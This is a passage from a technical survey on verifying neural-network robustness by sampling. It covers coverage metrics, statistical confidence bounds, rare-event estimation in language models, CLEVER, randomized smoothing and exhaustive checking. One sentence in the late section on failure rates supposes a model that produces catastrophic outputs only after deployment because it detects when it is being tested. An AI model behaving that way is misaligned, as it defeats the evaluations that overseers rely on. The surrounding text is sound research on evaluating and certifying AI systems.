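The bound on N holds for any placement of the points, including low-discrepancy sequences such as Halton's. These sequences mainly improve estimates of averages, such as a detector's average score over all scenes. With random points, the typical error of such an estimate is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many points. With a Halton sequence and a reasonably well-behaved score, the error is at most proportional to (log N)^d / N, which eventually falls much faster than 1/√N when d is two or three.

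With 784 coordinates, that expression doesn't start to fall until N exceeds e^784, or about 10^340. It is only an upper limit, and a sequence may do better in practice, especially if few of the coordinates matter. Halton's method has another problem, because it uses a different prime number as the base for each coordinate, and the 784th prime is 6,007. The last coordinate therefore takes the values 1/6007, 2/6007, 3/6007 and so on, and after a thousand points it has covered only the lowest sixth of its range. The coordinate before it uses base 5,987 and takes nearly the same values, so the last two pixels would brighten at nearly the same rate.

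Even a sequence that achieved low discrepancy could leave wide gaps. With a discrepancy of 0.01, a box with 1% of the region's volume can still contain no sample points. In 784 dimensions, such a box can be 99.4% as wide as the region in every coordinate.

### A region that is almost entirely safe

Random sampling does much better when coverage is measured by volume, because it can estimate the share of the region that violates a property regardless of the number of coordinates. But even when that share is tiny, it may contain counterexamples that an adversary can find easily.

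Suppose a linear classifier with output f gives all 784 pixels the same positive weight w, and its answer is correct while f is positive. Each pixel may change by up to ε. Lowering every pixel by ε reduces f the most, by 784wε. Let the margin, the value of f at the original image, be half of that, or 392wε. An adversary can then reach the boundary by lowering every pixel by ε/2, and lowering every pixel by ε brings f down to −392wε.

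At a random point of the box, some pixels go up and others go down, so most of their effects cancel. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often they fail to cancel. If d independent quantities each vary within a range of width b, their sum falls t or more below its average with probability at most

exp(−2t²/(d·b²))

Each pixel's contribution to f varies within a range of width b = 2wε, and crossing the boundary requires t = dwε/2. Substituting these gives exp(−d/8), which is about 3 × 10^−43 for d = 784.

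A computer that had tested 10^18 random points per second since the Big Bang would have had at most about a one in eight million chance of finding a single failure. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose here, and a sharper calculation puts the failing share below 10^−139. Random sampling would lead to the correct conclusion that almost all of this box is safe, but the network isn't robust on it.

The size of the effect depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compare the size of box at which an adversary can first change the class with the size at which some small fixed share of random points do so. For a linear classifier, the second is larger by a factor of roughly

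‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

which is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With 784 equal weights the ratio is √784 = 28, and for weights in a random direction it is typically about 0.8 times that. If a single pixel decides the answer, the ratio is 1. A margin of half the worst-case change would then leave a quarter of the box misclassified, and a handful of random samples would probably reveal it.

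### Random noise and the nearest error in real networks

A deep network's boundary between classes curves, but it may be close to flat near a given image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the boundary curves little enough, a random change must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the class, where d is the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet photographs, √d is about 400.

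They also consider mostly random searches, in which an attacker picks m directions at random and looks for the smallest harmful change that combines them. The predicted factor is √(d/m), and on four image classifiers the average result was within 10% of this for every m from d/4 down to d/100. At d/100 the factor is only 10, so the changes found by an attacker who can optimise over a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions can be far smaller than random noise would have to be. Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, and their estimate was again accurate. Rounding an image's colour values has much the same effect as adding this kind of noise, and most photographs kept their class when the researchers reduced each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels.

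If noise does cause errors, their frequency indicates how close the nearest one is. For a linear classifier, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the relationship as

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in each coordinate, μ is the share of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the error.

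Ford and colleagues then used PGD to search for the nearest errors of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. They argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because their distances are roughly what the error rate in noise implies.

This makes random sampling useful as a warning. A tester who finds that 1% of noisy images fail has good reason to expect an adversarial example much closer to the original. Finding no errors is far less informative. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), keeping every error at least 5 units away requires an error rate below 10^−15, which is too low to check by running noisy images.

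The formula also fails on some networks. One MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples was more robust than an ordinary classifier to small worst-case changes but less accurate under Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). Its boundary isn't close to flat, so its error rate under noise predicts the distance to its nearest error poorly.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured directly how often random sampling misses a known weakness. They attacked each image with a gradient method and recorded the size of the smallest attack that worked. Around each vulnerable image they then drew 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size, and counted the image as exposed if any of them changed its class. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes and took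 the median. These are the results on images that the networks had not seen in training:

| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Exposed at 2× | Exposed at 5× | Exposed at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
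| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

2,000 random samples almost always miss the counterexamples in a region, even when the region is twice as wide as it needs to be to contain one. Sampling does worst on ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images.

Sampling still did much better than the theory in the same paper suggests. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, the share of a ball of radius δ beyond it is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at 10×, this is about 10^−7, so 2,000 samples should expose at most one vulnerable image in 5,000, but they exposed two in five. Curved boundaries may account for some of the difference. The attack may also have overstated the distance, since it follows a single direction and a nearer error may lie in another. Even a modest overstatement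 would be enough, because the share is so sensitive to distance. If the nearest error were at 60% of the recorded distance, 2,000 samples would have a better than even chance of finding one even with a flat boundary.

Researchers now often report the share of random changes that leave a network's answer correct, under the name probabilistic robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it as a goal for training. The measure barely separates networks whose worst-case behaviour is very different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 229 networks trained in different ways. Three versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, gave these results on CIFAR-10:

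| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct under random changes of up to 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The middle column covers only images that the network classified correctly before any change. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. Between the second row and the third, accuracy under attack rises from zero to nearly half, but the share of random changes handled correctly rises by only half a percentage point, so random testing would hardly have distinguished the two networks. The second network is the better choice for a user who faces only random noise, because it is ten points more accurate on unaltered images, but it is useless to a user who faces an adversary.

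Volume in pixel space may also be the wrong measure of coverage, because so few of the images in a pixel box are realistic. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task in which the correct answer is always known. Ordinary test errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, but restricting the search to images that the task could generate removed 90% of them. A sample of realistic images may therefore be fairly representative of what users will encounter, while covering almost none of the box that a verifier works with.

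### Coverage of the network's internal states

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests execute. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains that covering more statements raises the chance of finding a problem in them. This measure is useless for a feed-forward network because every input passes through the same layers, so a single run executes almost all of the code.

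*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of the network's neurons whose value exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t on some test input) / (all neurons)

The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The argument for using neuron coverage is that it varies between test sets and between networks, whereas code coverage barely does. Huang and colleagues argue in their 2018 survey that high coverage under such criteria suggests that the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so undetected faults are less likely.

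Plain neuron coverage is crude, because it treats a neuron as fully tested once it has exceeded the threshold a single time. DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, looks at the values more closely. *TensorFuzz* (2018) and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describe its main measures:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections, and counts the share of sections that the tests reach.
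- **Boundary coverage** counts how often the tests push neurons above or below that range. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper side.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Other criteria are based on relationships between neurons or between datasets. One measure in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tests whether changing one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. It adapts a rule for testing logical conditions in conventional programs. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data.

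In the toy network, two points can achieve 100% neuron coverage without revealing that a property is false. With a threshold of 0, the inputs (0, 1) and (2, −1) together activate all four hidden units. Their outputs are 6 and −18, so both satisfy the false property f > −30.

A much stricter criterion would require a test for every combination of on and off units that can occur. On the square there are five, one for each of the network's linear pieces. The centre and four corners reach four of them, and (0, −0.5), where both first-layer units are off, reaches the fifth. All six points satisfy f > −30, but the output can vary within a piece, and none of the points lies in the violating triangle. The criterion is also impractical for a large network, which may have exponentially many combinations.

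Coverage could still be worth measuring if test sets with higher coverage tended to find more faults, but the evidence for this is weak. The fog and rotations in *DeepTest*, for example, might have revealed the same errors without the use of neuron coverage. *DeepXplore* assesses the benefit of coverage partly by the diversity of its generated inputs, measured by their distance from the original images. Diversity could plausibly help testers find faults, but it doesn't measure how many they find. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Coverage might still help testers find other kinds of fault, but the limited correlation undermines using a coverage score as evidence that a network is robust.

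Proponents can defend a more modest use of coverage measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide DNNCov, a tool that reports several of these measures for a given test set. They intend it partly for judging whether testing is adequate, which requires coverage to track faults. They also offer it for comparing the measures and inspecting a network's internals during testing, neither of which requires this.

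Coverage scores are also hard to interpret when the tests are confined to one region. The usual denominator includes every neuron, and k-multisection coverage includes every value range seen in training, but a small box around one photograph may allow only a fraction of these. A score of 60% could therefore mean that the tests missed many reachable states or that they reached all of them. Running more inputs can't settle which, because a state that no sample has reached may still be reachable. If an over-approximation shows that a unit's upper bound over the box is at or below the activation threshold, no test there can activate the unit, so it can safely be left out of the count.

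## What follows when every sampled point passes?

If every sampled point passes, the property holds at those points, but without further assumptions it could still fail elsewhere in the region. However many points are sampled, extra ReLU units could give the network a narrow dip between them without changing its output at any of them. On the toy network's square, for example, the centre and all four corners satisfy f > −30, but the property fails elsewhere in the square.

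A tester can conclude something about the unsampled inputs only if they know something about the network or chose the points in a way that supports a statistical claim.

### When one point can stand for many

Software testers worked on this problem in the 1970s. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proved that a properly structured test can show that a program has no errors. The proof requires two things of the criterion for choosing test sets:

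- It is reliable if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail.
- It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that meets it fails.

Suppose one test set that meets the criterion passes. Every other test set that meets it then passes too, by reliability. If the program had an error, at least one of these test sets would fail, by validity. None does, so the program is correct.

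It is hard to show that a criterion is both reliable and valid. No computable criterion has both properties for every program, though a criterion can easily have one of them by accident. For example, "test the centre and the four corners" allows only one test set on the toy network, so it is trivially reliable. But it isn't valid for f > −30, because that test set misses the error.

*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) refined the theory by dividing the inputs into groups. A group is a revealing subdomain if, whenever one input in it fails, every input in it fails. A single pass then proves the property for the whole group, and one pass from each group proves it for the whole region.

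A tester makes this assumption whenever they use one sampled point to represent its neighbours. For f > −30 on the toy network, the violating triangle and the rest of the square are both revealing, but anyone who can draw the triangle already knows that the property is false. DLV's minimal steps rely on a similar assumption, which nobody could check on a real image classifier. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, later wrote that the purpose of testing is to uncover errors, not to certify correctness.

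### What random points add

Random sampling needs no assumption about the network. Suppose a share p of the region passes, and a tester draws n points independently and uniformly. All n pass with probability pⁿ. If p is below some fraction R, that probability is below Rⁿ. After n passes, the tester can therefore claim, with confidence

1 − Rⁿ

that at least a fraction R of the region satisfies the property. For a chosen confidence ψ, this takes n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R points. Neither the number of coordinates nor the size of the network affects the count:

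| Largest failing share | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of points needed, but making the limit on the failing share ten times smaller takes about ten times as many. No finite number of points lowers that limit to zero.

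On the toy network, the inputs that violate f > −30 cover 0.41% of the square, so 100 random points all miss them with probability 0.9959^100, or about 0.67. With 459 points, this still happens about 15% of the time. The tester would then correctly claim that at least 99% of the square passes, even though the property is false. Finding a counterexample with 99% probability takes 1,133 points.

The 99% confidence means that if more than 1% of a region fails, the chance that 459 random points all pass is below 1%. It is easy to misread as a 99% probability that the network is robust.

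Calculating that probability requires a prior. One tester might give even odds that the region contains no failures at all, and otherwise consider every failing share from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 459 passes, this tester's probability of no failures is 460/461, or 99.8%. A second tester might also start at even odds but spread the other half of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 down to 10^−50. After the same 459 passes, the second tester's probability of no failures is only 51.5%. The second prior is reasonable, since the linear classifier in the previous section had a failing share below 10^−42 and was still easy to attack. Almost all of the first tester's certainty comes from assuming that tiny failing shares are unlikely.

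The formula requires independent points from the distribution that the claim is about, so it doesn't apply to grids, Halton points or the results of an attack. If the toy network's five points had been random, they would have supported 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the square passes. A developer who retrains the network on the failures needs a fresh sample. Checking more regions also makes a false claim more likely. A tester who checks 100 regions with 459 points each, when slightly more than 1% of every region fails, should expect about one false claim.

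### Bounds on the output

A tester can also use the lowest sampled output as an estimated lower bound, without choosing a threshold in advance. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the region has an output no lower than this. The claim is wrong only if all n points miss the fraction 1 − R of the region with the lowest outputs. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out such "tolerance limits" in the 1940s, and they hold for any distribution of outputs.

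An interval from the lowest to the highest sampled output takes more points, because it can leave out outputs at both ends. Wilks's formula for its confidence is

1 − nR^(n−1) + (n − 1)Rⁿ

The formula follows from how the n sampled outputs divide the distribution into n + 1 gaps. Before sampling, the shares of the distribution in these gaps are statistically interchangeable, so the combined share of the lowest and highest gaps, which lie outside the interval, has the same distribution as that of the lowest two. The probability that the interval covers at least a fraction R therefore equals the probability that at least two of the n points land in the lowest 1 − R of the distribution. Subtracting the probabilities that no points land there, Rⁿ, and that exactly one does, n(1 − R)R^(n−1), from 1 gives the formula.

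For 95% confidence and R = 95%, an interval with two estimated ends needs 93 points, compared with 59 for a single bound. For 99% and 99%, it needs 662 instead of 459. Marzari and colleagues, who use sampled intervals inside a verifier, state the confidence as 1 − Rⁿ even for an interval with two estimated ends. This overstates the confidence. At R = 95%, 59 points give such an interval a confidence of only about 80%, rather than the 95% given by the formula. They also note that Wilks's approach doesn't limit how far the remaining outputs can lie outside the interval.

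### Estimating failures too rare to hit

Plain random sampling needs roughly 100/q points to estimate the share q of inputs that fail to within about 10% of its value. For a share of one in ten billion, that is a trillion runs of the network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of runs with multi-level splitting, a method that dates from work on particle physics in 1951. Multi-level splitting scores how close each input comes to violating the property, whereas plain sampling records only whether the input passes.

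On the toy network the output itself can be the score. The figures here are exact shares of the square, which a real run would only estimate:

1. Draw points at random and find the level below which a tenth of the outputs lie. It is about −18.1.
2. Keep only the points below that level and copy them until the original number is restored. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the square or raises the output above −18.1.
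3. Find the level below which a tenth of the new outputs lie, about −28.3, and repeat the copying and moving.
4. Count the points with outputs of −30 or less. They make up about 41% of the latest set.

The estimated failing share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.41%. None of the three factors is very small, so a moderate number of points is enough to estimate each one. Estimating a failing share of 10^−10 would take about ten rounds.

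Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties, and they knew 172 were false because it is small enough to verify exactly. Plain sampling with 10 billion points per property found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting found a counterexample for each of them, usually in about three seconds instead of three minutes, and correctly estimated zero for the 328 true properties. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, its estimates agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare.

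If the property is true, the levels would keep approaching the threshold without end, so the search stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum. In one experiment that minimum was e^−250, or about 10^−109. This is far smaller than any share that plain sampling could rule out, but the zero is less secure than the 1 − Rⁿ claim because it depends on the random steps reaching all the inputs that remain below each level. If the failures form an isolated pocket and the nearby scores don't indicate that it exists, the surviving points may gather elsewhere. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using the method because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

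### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested other estimators on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each task was to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. They first ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The estimators then had only 2^16 (65,536) runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

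Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common, and corrects for the change by counting each occurrence as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the input x in the original and new distributions. On the toy network, a tester could sample only from the strip with x₁ between 1.8 and 2, which contains the whole violating triangle and is a twentieth of the square. About 8% of points in the strip violate f > −30, and each counts as 1/20, which gives 0.41% again. The probability that a hundred points all miss the triangle is now only 0.02%. But if the tester had chosen a strip of the same width along the left-hand edge, the estimate would be zero however many points they drew.

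Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find promising inputs. One version treated each position in the input separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it exploit combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that triggers the output. Their main method of this kind splits the activations just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n real runs provide n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but methods that don't need a triggering input could still work where searching for one is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where nobody can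 feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, importance sampling on tokens often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Treating uncorrelated activations as independent mainly causes overestimates, since they can still depend on each other. In a safety test, a false zero is more dangerous than an overestimate. The paper proposes returning to splitting, with adaptive levels like those of Webb and colleagues.

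Both papers study narrow settings. Wu and Hilton build random inputs from independently chosen tokens, and their "behaviour" is a single output token. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study something closer to ordinary use in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They ask how likely a model is to give dangerous instructions to at least one of many thousands of users when it has given none in testing.

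A language model usually picks its words at random, so each query has its own probability p of producing the bad answer. A query that passes with p = 0.01 is much more worrying than one that passes with p = 10^−9, and a simple pass doesn't distinguish them. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows

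log S(ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to find the worst query to expect among many more.

In one comparison, researchers used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their misuse tests, forecasts of the worst query were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

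This is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the line is fitted to ten points. The forecasts also assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adjust their queries in response to the model's answers.

### CLEVER and its critics

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses sampling to estimate how far an input can move before its class could change. If the classifier's margin at x₀ is g(x₀), and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance within a radius R_max, then no input within

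min(g(x₀)/L, R_max)

of x₀ has a different class. Given the true L, this is a proof. CLEVER estimates L by computing the gradient at random points in several batches and keeping the steepest slope from each batch. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, because that distribution has a highest possible value, and uses this value as L.

In the toy network, estimating L from sampled slopes can give an unsafe radius. At the centre f is 6, which exceeds −30 by 36. The true L on the square is 41, which gives a safe radius of 0.88, and the nearest counterexample is 1.82 away. But the slopes are that steep on only about a fifth of the square, and ten random points all miss that part about 11% of the time. When they do, the steepest slope they can have is 18. Using 18 as L would give a radius of 36/18 = 2, which covers the entire square, including the counterexamples.

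More samples solve the problem on the toy network, but *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a network on which they don't. Rounding the inputs of any fragile network to 255 levels hardly changes its answers, but it turns the output into a step function that is flat almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER gives the network the high robustness score of a constant function.

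Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but he replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a random point is to land on one. Numerical rounding in an ordinary network can have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. If a rounding step hides the gradient, the designer can compute gradients as though the step left its input unchanged, which it nearly does. They tried this on an ImageNet classifier, with rounded colour values and with JPEG compression. When the target was the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression,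 so the transformations no longer made the network look more robust. An attack needed an average change of 0.206 on the unmodified network. The scores were below that figure, as estimates of a lower bound should be.

The reply deals with the staircase when the designer knows about it, but it doesn't answer Goodfellow's main point, which is that the score is still an estimate from a finite sample and the true L may be larger. One would hope to see an average score below the average attack distance, but that doesn't show that any particular score is a valid lower bound.

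### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtain a worst-case guarantee from random samples by replacing any given classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image.

Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x class A with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

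(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where distance is ordinary Euclidean distance and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes looks for the least favourable f. Moving x by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even that classifier still gives A to a share

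Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

of the moved cloud. This is more than half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so g's answer stays the same.

A proof about every input in a ball therefore needs only the failure rate of f under noise at the ball's centre, which random sampling can estimate well. The formula 1 − Rⁿ applies directly. If 459 noisy copies all get class A, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99% confidence, and with two classes the certified radius is 2.33σ. Raising the lower limit on p_A to 0.999999 takes 4.6 million copies and only about doubles the radius, to 4.75σ. The remaining uncertainty is whether the sample was misleading, and the user can make that as unlikely as they want by drawing more samples.

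On ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet. The method uses only the outputs of f, so the base network can have any size or design.

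However, the certificate applies only to g. The original f could misclassify a tiny patch of images right next to x. Noise would almost never land in that patch, so p_A would hardly change and the certificate would still hold for g. A company that deploys f therefore has no guarantee from the certificate. Deploying g takes many runs of f per answer, and because g's probabilities can only be estimated, the answer has a small chance of differing from g's.

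For a linear classifier, f and g are identical, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. In the previous section's example, which has 784 equal weights, the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of 14ε, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel. Random points in the box practically never cross it. But with Gaussian noise of σ = 6ε, about 1% of the noisy images cross, and the formula gives 6ε × 2.33, or 14ε. Sampling detects the boundary here because the noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but the formula guarantees a minimum distance only for the smoothed version.

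### Failure rates when someone chooses the input

Webb and colleagues argue that for many applications, the failure rate matters more than whether any failure exists. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. Measuring the rate also shows trends that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its failure rate for changes of up to 0.2 fell, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. The verification method they used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

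An adversary doesn't draw inputs at random. Webb and colleagues concede this, and say that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary. Wu and Hilton add that even without an adversary, inputs that were rare in training may become common in use.

If no input is more than K times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most K times the measured rate. A change of weather or camera might make some images ten or a hundred times as common, but the bound is still useful if the measured rate is low enough. An adversary who can submit any image can put all the probability on one input, which makes K too large for the bound to be useful.

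Many attackers are less capable than that. Someone who can't compute gradients and has to guess will need about a million attempts on average to find a failure with a rate of one in a million, and the service may notice. But at a billion queries a day, the same rate means about 1,000 failures a day, which might be tolerable for mislabelled photographs but not for instructions for a chemical weapon. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can become high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

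Wu and Hilton suggest estimating a failure rate to look for catastrophic outputs that a model would produce only after deployment, for example because it detects when it is being tested. The tester would choose an input distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. In principle this could rule out failures, because if the failure rate is lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input fails. For the box of handwritten digits in the first section, with every image equally likely, the tester would have to show that the failure rate is below about 10^−1100.

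## When do finitely many points prove the property for the whole region?

Finitely many runs can prove a property for a whole region if the region contains few enough distinct inputs to run them all. They can also prove it if there is a proved limit on how fast the output changes between points, or if the network's shape determines where its lowest output lies.

### Running every input

The pixels of a digital image take whole-number values, so a region of such images is finite. Running the network on every image in the region proves the property without any assumption about the network. The number of images limits this method. If an attacker can change any one pixel of a 784-pixel grey-scale digit to any of the 255 other values, there are 199,920 altered images, and a computer that runs 10,000 a second checks them in 20 seconds. Changing two pixels gives about 20 billion more images, which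 would take 23 days to check, and the images with three changed pixels would take over 4,000 years.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, keep the number manageable by considering only the images that one transformation can produce, such as rotating a photograph by up to 2 degrees. That range contains infinitely many angles, but pixel positions are whole numbers too, so many angles give the same image after rounding. Their tool, VeriVis, runs the network once on each distinct image.

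To find the distinct rotations, VeriVis follows each pixel along its circle around the centre of the image. The pixel's rounded position changes only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates the angle of every crossing for every pixel and sorts the angles into one list. Between neighbouring angles on the list, no pixel's rounded position changes, so the image stays the same.

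These are the maximum numbers of versions of a 224 × 224 photograph, with the average time VeriVis took to check them on the image classifier VGG-19, using a laptop with a graphics processor:

| Transformation | Range | Distinct images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three directions | 3 | 1.1 s |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 s |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times | 32,512 | 3.8 min |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 12 min |
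| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 31 min |

VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could also apply it to five commercial image-recognition services. But each query cost $0.001 and took up to a second, so checking the rotations of one photograph would have cost about $95 and taken up to a day, and they tried only transformations that were cheaper to check.

Pei and colleagues tested the classifier MobileNet on 100,000 images, using four transformations that each produce only three or four versions of an image. MobileNet kept its answer on every version for between 28.5% and 34.6% of the images, depending on the transformation. The brightness settings that caused failures followed no obvious pattern, so testing a few settings would not have reliably predicted the results for the rest. Exhaustive testing with VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failing brightness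 settings as a gradient search did. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of exhaustive testing, because one failing setting is enough to refute the property.

Combining transformations multiplies the counts. Nine sizes of blur, 200 brightness settings and 400 shifts give 720,000 versions of a photograph, and adding the rotations gives about 69 billion. The proof is also limited to the images that the transformation code produces. A picture taken with the camera tilted by one degree differs slightly from the computed rotation, and may not be among them.

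### A limit on how fast the output can change

If the region is infinite or too large to enumerate, a Lipschitz constant can connect the tested points to the rest. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Then for every input x within r of a tested point c,

f(x) ≥ f(c) − Lr

If every input in the region is within r of some tested point, the minimum of f over the region is at least the lowest tested output minus Lr.

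On the toy network's square, the output is steepest where f = −27x₁ + 14x₂. Moving both inputs by up to r can change the output there by up to 27r + 14r, so L is 41 in the maximum norm. A 12 × 12 grid divides the square into cells 1/3 wide, so every point is within r = 1/6 of a cell's centre, and Lr is about 6.83. The lowest of the network's outputs at the 144 centres is −29, at (11/6, 7/6). The output on the whole square is therefore at least −29 − Lr, or about −35.83, which proves f > −40.

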